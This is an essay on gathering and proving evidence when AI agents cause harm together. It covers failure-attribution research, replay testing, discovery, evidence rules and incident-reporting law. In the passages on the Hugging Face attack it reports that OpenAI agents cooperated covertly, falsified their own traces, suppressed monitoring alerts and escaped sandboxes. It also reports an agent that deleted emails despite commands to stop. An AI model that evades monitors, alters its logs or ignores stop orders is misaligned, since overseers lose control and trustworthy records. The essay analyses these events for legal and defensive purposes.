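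The pharmacy case shows why recording inputs matters. A log of outputs alone would show that the stock agent chose a double-strength tablet, that the dosing agent wrote "take two tablets", and that the dispatch agent confirmed the parcel. It would not show whether the change of strength reached the dosing agent. If the change never arrived, the fault was in the connection the group built. If it arrived and the agent's software ignored it, the group has a better argument that the vendor should have warned it.

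To reveal the failure, the group would need at least the following records, all marked with the time and the same order number.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The stock agent's full output, including the substitution field | The new strength was on file before the label existed |
| The dosing agent's input, exactly as it arrived | Whether the change of strength reached the agent |
| The text the dosing agent's software passed to its language model | Whether the software dropped the field |
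| The label | The instructions assumed the usual tablet |
| The dispatch agent's input and confirmation | Nobody had asked it to compare strengths |
| The version and settings of each agent that day | What an expert would need to repeat the run |

An investigator could find the mismatch from these records without reading the agents' reasoning. But no trace would show that the group never ran a trial order, because a trace covers only what happened while the agents were working.

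### How often tools find the right agent and step

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a complete trace can support several explanations of a failure. Analyzing a trace by hand is also slow, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) began this line of work. It covers 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to identify the responsible agent and the decisive error. Depending on the method, the model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half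 that contained the error.

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step worked best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. Many later authors quote these figures together, although they come from different methods. Both are averages over two kinds of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. On the same average, choosing a step at random would have been right 11.6% of the time, only 2.6 percentage points below the best method.

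Tools have improved since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that traces how information passed from step to step, then looks for the error that started the trouble. On failures from a hand-built system, it found the agent that made the error in 74.1% of cases and the step where the error occurred in 32.8%. On failures from automatically generated teams, it found the agent in 66.7% and the step in 50.0%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model's internal signals as the model processes the record of the failure. It found the step in 33.3% of failures from the hand-built system and 45.4% of those from automatically generated teams.

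A newer model alone is not enough. Jin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, with the simple step-by-step method. It found the right step in 19.0% of the failures from the hand-built system and 32.0% of the other failures.

Scores are much higher on easier cases. After training on similar examples, ReCast found the faulty step in 91.4% of failures in a dataset where researchers had planted a single error in each run. A planted error has one clear origin, which an interaction failure often lacks.

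Some scores also reflect how people labelled the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied single agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Replays confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing, so no action had made success impossible. In those cases, the label marked where the agent stopped, usually near the end. Always choosing the last step, whatever the record contained, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures that replays could confirm, this method did little better than chance.

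### Does 74% accuracy prove a civil case?

In most American and English civil cases, the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not to be true. A tool that identifies the right agent in 74% of test cases does not necessarily meet this standard, because its accuracy across those cases is not the probability that it is right about a particular accident.

Suppose such a tool identifies the dosing agent as the one at fault, and that its wrong answers are split evenly between the two agents not at fault. If no other evidence favours any of the three, there is a 74% chance that the dosing agent was at fault. But suppose the other evidence had put that chance at only 10%, and at 45% for each of the others. In 1,000 such cases, the tool would identify the dosing agent correctly 74 times and wrongly 117 times. Those answers would be right only 39% of the time, which is too low.

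Courts may also refuse to decide a case on a percentage alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver off course at night, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough to show the bus belonged to the company. A tool's general success rate is similarly weak evidence unless something in the trace, such as a missing field, supports the tool's answer.

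The 74% figure is also limited because it measures only how often the tool agreed with the experts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts label 289 runs independently. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had blamed, and 56.1% were blamed by just one expert. In one example, the experts differed because one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

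According to In and colleagues, earlier studies underrated the models by accepting only one answer as correct. The criticism is fair, and accepting more than one answer may help developers, who can fix several weak points at once. It does not help much in court, where each side could hire an honest expert and get a different answer.

These tools are more useful for finding patterns over many failures. On the hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall, although they were often wrong about individual runs. A deployer that ran such a tool over six months of failures could learn which agent needed attention. If the deployer ignored the result, a victim could use it to show what the deployer should have known.

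### When the cause is a combination

Searching for one decisive step can give a misleading answer when several acts cause the harm together. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), failures in multi-agent systems often result from several interacting stages, yet in many studies researchers still look for one responsible agent or step.

Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and did not. Suppose the dispatch agent's job had included checking the tablet's strength. Given the same trace, Chen and colleagues would blame the dispatch agent, while Zhang and colleagues would blame the stock agent if they considered the substitution a mistake, or the dosing agent if they did not.

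The overdose required both a stronger tablet and a label written for the usual one, so a test that changes one act at a time assigns 100% of the responsibility to each, for a total of 200%. Shah (2026) explains this mathematical problem in *Causal Agent Replay*.

Shah's solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. For every order in which the acts could be added, it identifies the act that completes the harm. Whichever of the substitution and the label comes second completes the overdose. Each does so in one of the two orders, so each gets a share of one half. Shah tested the method on a simulated failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong. It gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero, for a total close to the correct 0.91.

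A jury could reasonably assign the stock agent's vendor much less than half of the blame, even though the agent had an equal share in causing the harm, because it did what a pharmacy needs when a product runs out. The calculation also divides responsibility only among the steps in the trace, so it would assign none to the pharmacy group's decision to connect the agents without testing them, which may be the most careless act in the case.

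### Replaying the run with one agent changed

A decisive error is one whose correction would have changed the outcome. Most tools use a language model to read the trace and judge what would have happened, without making the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading cannot separate the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers who attribute a failure to part of an agent's history to support the claim by rerunning the system with that part changed.

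In the pharmacy case, an expert would restore the order, the stock levels and the messages to their state just before the dosing agent acted. The expert would replace that agent with a version that reads the substitution field, let the rest of the system continue, and check the resulting label. The expert would have to use simulated tools so that the test didn't send out more wrong parcels.

One rerun would prove little, because the agents' outputs vary. Suppose the original system produces a wrong label in 30% of runs. It would still produce five correct labels in a row about 17% of the time, so five from the changed system would be weak evidence that the change made a difference. Twenty in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the original would produce that result in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of 20 runs. The expert also has to rerun the unchanged system to measure how often it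 fails.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to test models on 62 failures by single agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. A model studies each failure and proposes one replacement action. The researchers then run the rest of the task five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, and score the model by the difference in success rates. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models could be due to chance. There were five failures that no model could repair.

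Reruns can mislead in other ways. Shah notes that commercial models may give varying answers even at settings meant to remove randomness. If an expert has an agent redo an early decision, every later step is redone too, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still prevents the failure.

The restored starting point may be wrong as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and made five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. An expert should therefore compare reruns with the original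 trace as well as with one another. The experiment does not show how often such a gap would change a verdict, because the final result was the same in every case and the system involved no language model.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an action can make a run succeed without correcting the original error, so a successful repair does not prove who was at fault. This often doesn't matter for a negligence claim. If the pharmacy system produces wrong labels in 95 of 100 reruns, and adding a cross-check stops all 95 parcels, the patient has strong evidence that the missing check caused the overdose.

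The patient would still have to show that a careful company would have thought of the check beforehand. Models that explain a failure well may be poor at preventing one. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live, with one chance to intervene. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but was the weakest of five live supervisors.

### What investigators learned from OpenAI's records

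METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a good test of what records can prove on a large scale. METR reports that the investigators had about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Over three visits to OpenAI, they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which the company provided free. METR took no payment.

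Nobody could read that much in six days, so the investigators relied on AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace they were reading. METR worried that this made the agents' reasoning and deception look better than they were, or their coordination more impressive. It found no case of an analyst lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

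The human investigators also misread the records. According to METR, they at first thought a word that appeared throughout the messages was the name of a phase in the agents' project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An outside expert with only the two days originally planned would probably have got this wrong.

The investigators could not query the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. That ruled out replaying the attack with one agent changed. METR therefore relied on the records and on judgement to conclude that the group achieved things no single agent could have.

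OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR says the public report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its findings.

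Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the traces. Every case METR found was a small test that was easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that some agents had altered their records without leaving signs. A court therefore needs evidence from another source to support a trace from an agent with access to its own records.

METR had some of that support, because the message board and the traces were largely separate records of the same events. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their traces had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many traces had gaps, so they estimated that the traces included just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

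These checks were enough to establish that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had cooperated in the attack. A few missing or false entries would not change that conclusion. The records are much less conclusive about fine details, such as exactly when an agent took a particular action, because the traces had no times for individual actions and the investigators had to reconstruct them.

The investigation was easier because OpenAI owned the models, kept the agents' raw reasoning and answered the investigators' questions. The pharmacy group rents its agents from three vendors and may not be able to get even the text that each agent's software sent to its model.

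### Can you trust an agent's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text doesn't always reveal what influenced the model, even though it can look like an admission of wrongdoing or evidence of innocence.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers, by slipping hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and the rates may be different for newer ones. But the experiment shows that a model's reasoning can leave out a factor that changed its answer.

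A model's failure to express doubt is also weak evidence that it could not have detected a problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and others, who showed models the same false statements either as the models' own earlier thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the statements seemed to come from elsewhere. An agent that repeats its own mistake without comment might have caught the same mistake in a message from another agent.

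An agent's internal activity sometimes reveals more than its transcript. Naagarajan and Streif tested methods for telling failed runs from successful ones, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that measured the agent's internal activity scored 0.787, while a language model that read the transcript scored 0.433, no better than guessing. The study tested how well the methods detected failure, not whether they could explain motives, but it suggests that a fluent and polite transcript is poor evidence that a run went well. A deployer that rents its model usually has no access to the internal activity.

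Written reasoning was very informative in the OpenAI case. METR found that agents wrote openly about cheating and recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They were very interested in changing the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full trace could have read it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. This openness makes the admissions more believable. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might write something different.

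An admission is more convincing when other records support it. METR could compare what agents wrote about joining the attack with the messages they sent and the commands they ran. In the pharmacy, the dosing agent might write in its reasoning that it used "the strength on the order". The record of its input would show which strength that was, and a replay with the new strength would show whether having that information would have changed the result.

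## How can courts and regulators obtain and test that evidence?

Courts can order a company to hand over its agents' records, and many regulators can demand them before anyone sues. The records must still exist when they are requested, and someone must show that they are genuine. American judges have plenty of experience with ordinary computer logs but very little with analyses written by AI models.

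### Keeping the records

In the United States, a company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if nobody has threatened one. A California appeals court said in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the duty begins when a suit is probable or likely to follow from an event. The case concerned a school's security video that newer footage had automatically overwritten.

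Agents' traces can disappear in the same way. Suppose the dosing agent's vendor deletes traces after 30 days. The patient goes into hospital on 3 March and the family complains on 5 March, but the pharmacy group waits until 20 April to ask the vendor to keep the trace, which the vendor deleted on 2 April. The group can hardly defend the deletion as routine, because a complaint about an overdose makes a suit likely. It could say that the trace belonged to the vendor, but many courts would ask whether the group had a legal right to obtain it, which depends on its contract with the vendor.

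In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the sanctions for losing electronic records that a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep and that nobody can replace. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the patient tell the jury about the missing trace. Harsher sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the trace was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A group that forgot to contact its vendor would therefore avoid these harsher sanctions.

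The rule doesn't say what happens when an agent destroys the evidence. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries in their traces, and OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The harsher sanctions depend on what a party to the lawsuit intended, and software cannot be a party. But a judge could find that a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence if it let its agents edit their own logs.

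On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told it to preserve its evidence. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) lists 11 categories of material, including internal investigations, employees' concerns about safeguards, and any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for losing evidence if a lawsuit follows. They also demanded that it not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop the type of hacking test that led to the attack.

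The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* calls such a notice the standard first step before litigation. OpenAI's duty to keep records had probably begun by the time it learned of the attack, but the letter makes it difficult for the company to claim it did not know which records mattered. One category in the letter covers the unreleased research model. If OpenAI keeps a working copy, an expert may one day be able to rerun part of the attack, which METR's investigators could not do.

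The pharmacy's patient should send a similar letter to the group and all three vendors, asking them to keep each agent's version and settings as well as the traces, because a vendor may replace its model within months.

### Getting the records from the company

Once a lawsuit has begun, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. In federal court, these demands must be proportionate to the needs of the case. A party can also inspect and test the other side's electronic records and demand documents from outsiders such as vendors. State courts have similar procedures.

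The patient can also require the group to choose someone to testify on its behalf. Under the federal rules, this witness must report what the organisation knows or can reasonably find out. This helps when the stock team knew about substitutions and the labelling team did not, because the witness has to ask both teams.

Vendors will often object that the records contain trade secrets. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), the plaintiffs in a tyre case wanted the formula for the rubber. A California appeal court held that they first had to show that the formula was reasonably necessary to prove their claim. If a party shows this, a judge can still limit who sees the secret and how they use it.

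The patient can avoid much of this argument by requesting only the substitution record, the text that the dosing agent received and the label. Together, these would show the mismatch without disclosing how the vendor trained its model. Proving how hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated would require far more evidence, though a judge could let an expert run tests on OpenAI's premises instead of ordering the company to release a model.

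A company may also refuse to hand over an investigation report that its lawyers ordered in preparation for a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to disclose a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The right to refuse covers the lawyers' analysis but not the underlying facts, so the traces remain open to discovery.

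State attorneys general can demand evidence without waiting for a lawsuit. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests of OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. One is for the name of everyone there who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, six of the requests repeat the 15 states' letter almost word for word. Gizmodo (2026) reported a deadline of 14 September.

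Some of the subpoena's instructions suit emails better than agent records. The subpoena calls for page images in folders of no more than 1,000 images each, along with searchable text and metadata. At 500 words a page, one trace of 2 million words would fill 4,000 pages. An investigator would do better to request the original files, because a program can use them to follow a message from one agent to the next.

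California served its own subpoena on 30 September. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had made public.

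OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Neither point answers the complaint about the subpoenas. But the state sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often negotiate what they must produce and then deliver the documents in stages. Now that the state has sued, it can ask the judge to decide whether OpenAI has produced enough.

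### Is the trace genuine?

Before a jury can consider a trace, the party offering it must authenticate it by giving enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the trace is what the party says it is. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can do this by describing the system that made the trace and showing that the system produces accurate results. A qualified person can often certify this in writing instead of testifying.

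An expert can show that nobody has changed a copy of a trace by comparing its hash value with that of the stored file. A hash value is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Matching codes prove only that the copy is the same as the stored file, so they can't show whether an agent falsified an entry before the system stored it.

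A separate record is therefore better protection. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A court could compare OpenAI's traces with Hugging Face's record of what the agents did on its machines. A deployer can keep a separate record by copying each message to storage that its agents cannot reach. In a 6 October post in its *Updates*, METR argues that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

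LASST and the state of California both sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack, so California's Evidence Code applies to those two cases instead of the federal rules. The two sets of rules are similar on authentication and hearsay. Both normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that it is true.

Hearsay rules apply to statements by people. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), California's Supreme Court held that a red-light camera's pictures and printed data were not hearsay, because a machine had made them. By the same reasoning, a record that the dosing agent received an order at 10:14 would not be hearsay. The agent's written reasoning is harder to classify because it resembles a person's explanation. A court would probably not call it hearsay either, but could still exclude it as unreliable.

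A trace may also contain notes written by people, such as a pharmacist's comment that a label looked wrong. The business-records exception can make these notes admissible. The company must make such records regularly in the course of its work, and it must have made the note at about the time of the event, using information from somebody who knew about it. The judge can still exclude the note if its source or the way it was made looks untrustworthy. A patient suing the pharmacy group often won't need this exception, because an employee's statements about their own job are usually admissible against the employer.

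An analysis that a model writes for a lawsuit six months after the incident is a document prepared for litigation, not a routine record made at the time. Courts distrust documents that a company prepares for its own case, and they have no good reason to trust one more because an AI wrote it.

### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets each requirement. Judges also consider whether the method can be tested, how often it is wrong, and whether other experts accept it.

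An engineer could probably explain a trace under this rule. They could show the jury where the change of strength disappeared, and other experts could repeat every step from the same files.

Automated failure attribution would be much harder to defend. Even the experts who label the test cases often disagree about which step was at fault, and a tool's error rate depends heavily on the kind of failure. California's courts also require general acceptance among specialists before they admit a new scientific technique, and no attribution tool seems close to meeting that requirement.

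An expert who uses AI to search the traces is in a better position if they check the results. Suppose a model reads 50,000 messages and marks those in which one agent gives work to another. The expert checks 100 of the marked messages at random and finds that 8 were marked incorrectly. The expert can then tell the court that the error rate among marked messages is probably between 4% and 15%. Checking a random sample of the unmarked messages would let the expert estimate how many the model missed.

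The expert should also keep a record of the model's version, the instructions and the answers. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a New York trust dispute had checked a financial calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three computers and got three slightly different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a hearing on its reliability.

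Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would have to meet that standard coming from a human witness. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. The federal courts' rules committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. It would still need Supreme Court approval and time for Congress to object, so on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

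The rule would affect an AI-written analysis far more than a plain trace, because a statement that "the dosing agent caused the overdose" is an expert opinion and a list of messages and times is not. An alert from an AI monitor could be treated as either, depending on what it is offered to prove. California would have to show that the monitor was reliable if it used the alert of 27 June to prove that OpenAI's agents had broken out. It would not have to do so if it used the alert only to show that OpenAI's staff had received a warning, because the alert's accuracy would not matter.

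### What EU law requires companies to log

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (the companies that develop such systems or have them developed) and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though other laws may require a different period.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The pharmacy's dosing agent might fall under the later date if it counts as medical software.

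The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a patient has three years to sue under the new product liability directive. A company could meet the minimum and still delete the logs long before a claim arrives. If it deletes relevant records, the directive's presumptions may help the patient, but the court will still not have those records.

The Act also leaves a gap when agents cause harm by interacting. It requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not expressly require a full copy of what one agent sent to another. A company might therefore log only outputs and leave out the inputs that someone investigating the pharmacy's overdose would need.

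Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, including a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property, and lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. The duty applies even if the system caused the harm indirectly, so it should cover a failure that passed through several agents. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption to critical infrastructure.

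The provider must then investigate. It must not change the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause until it has informed the authorities. After an overdose, an engineer's first instinct would be to repair the dosing agent, which could erase the only version that shows the fault. The group should switch the system off and save a copy before anyone repairs it.

Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This duty may not cover an attack by a model that its developer never put on the European market.

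### Why California may not have required a report

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a report to the office is not a public disclosure.

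*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the law has four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no such harm. New York and Illinois define the incidents in the same way.

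The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. KQED says without qualification that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's more careful reading is better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its agents would deceive the company or attack a stranger.

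They wrote in July 2026, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's later finding that agents had falsified their records makes the deception requirement easier to meet. The increased risk of catastrophe is still the hardest requirement to meet, because one intrusion with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report the attack, even though a regulator would want to know about such an event.

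A report might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena say that existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. They want developers to report unexpected events and safety failures before anyone is hurt, including those involving unreleased models. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen a safety law.

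### Should AI have its own accident investigators?

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that outside researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. It had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether agents colluded or tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

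Investigators would need extensive access to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

The investigation at OpenAI a few weeks later fell well short of this. Redwood Research praises OpenAI for setting an "excellent precedent" by sharing the agents' transcripts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. According to the investigators' report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, their scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. A court trying to decide whether OpenAI had ignored warnings would therefore have to get most of what it needed from other evidence.

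Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a plane crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI needs a regulator that can make companies cooperate and hand over evidence.

Smaller incidents may get no outside investigation. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) lists a case from February 2026 in which an agent deleted messages in bulk from the inbox of a director at Meta, despite an instruction not to act and repeated commands to stop. The usual explanation of this incident comes from the person who was running the agent, and nobody else has examined it.

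Air-accident investigation also addresses the fear that being honest with investigators will lead to paying damages. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and manufacturers take part in its investigations, but it investigates to prevent accidents, not to decide who should pay. Federal law bars the use of the Board's accident report in lawsuits for damages, but its investigators' factual reports are generally admissible, so victims can still prove what happened.

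AI companies have no comparable protection, and what they disclose can be used against them. California's complaint relies partly on what OpenAI told investigators about its loss of control over agents. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, but noted that other companies' models may have escaped too.

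American evidence law already gives companies some protection. If the pharmacy group adds a cross-check after the overdose, the patient generally cannot use that change to prove negligence. But many courts admit a company's report on its own accident, so the group may still hesitate to write down what went wrong.

The aviation model is better than keeping all the evidence secret, because it separates investigators' conclusions from the facts. Courts could refuse to admit an investigator's opinion about what caused an AI failure, while victims kept their right to the traces, alerts and test results. Victims of an interaction failure depend on the deployer's records, and if all the evidence were secret, a company could hide those records by giving them to an investigator. Reporting should also be compulsory, because a voluntary system would give the most protection to companies that were least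 open.

### Which evidence is most useful now?

This ranking applies to a claim that a deployer failed to take care over how its agents worked together. Evidence ranks higher if it shows what the company did or knew, if a court can easily admit it, and if the agents could not have altered it.

1. Deployment records come first because they show who connected the agents, what each could read and do, and who approved it. The company's own staff usually made them before the accident, and a jury can understand them without knowing how a model works.
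2. Alerts and the staff's responses show what the company knew and when. They are useful even if nobody understands why the agents misbehaved. They rank second because a first failure, like the pharmacy's, may come without any warning.
3. Test plans and results show which dangers the company looked for. A missing test can be just as revealing, but the victim must then prove that a careful company would have run it and that it would have exposed the fault.
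4. Messages and tool records can prove where information disappeared. They rank below the company's own decisions because they show what happened without showing that anyone was careless. Records that the agents could edit need support from another source.
5. Replays can show that a cross-check would have prevented the harm, which no ordinary record can do. But they require an expert, the original versions of the agents and an accurate copy of the starting conditions.
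6. An agent's written reasoning may explain why it acted, but it can leave out what really influenced the agent. It is most useful when messages or commands confirm it.
7. AI-written summaries help people find the important parts of millions of words. A court should rely on the passages they lead to, and on an expert who has measured how often the summaries are wrong.
8. Automated blame assignment comes last. It is often wrong about individual failures, and it usually names one agent or step when the harm came from a combination. It can tell an investigator where to look first, but it should not decide who pays.
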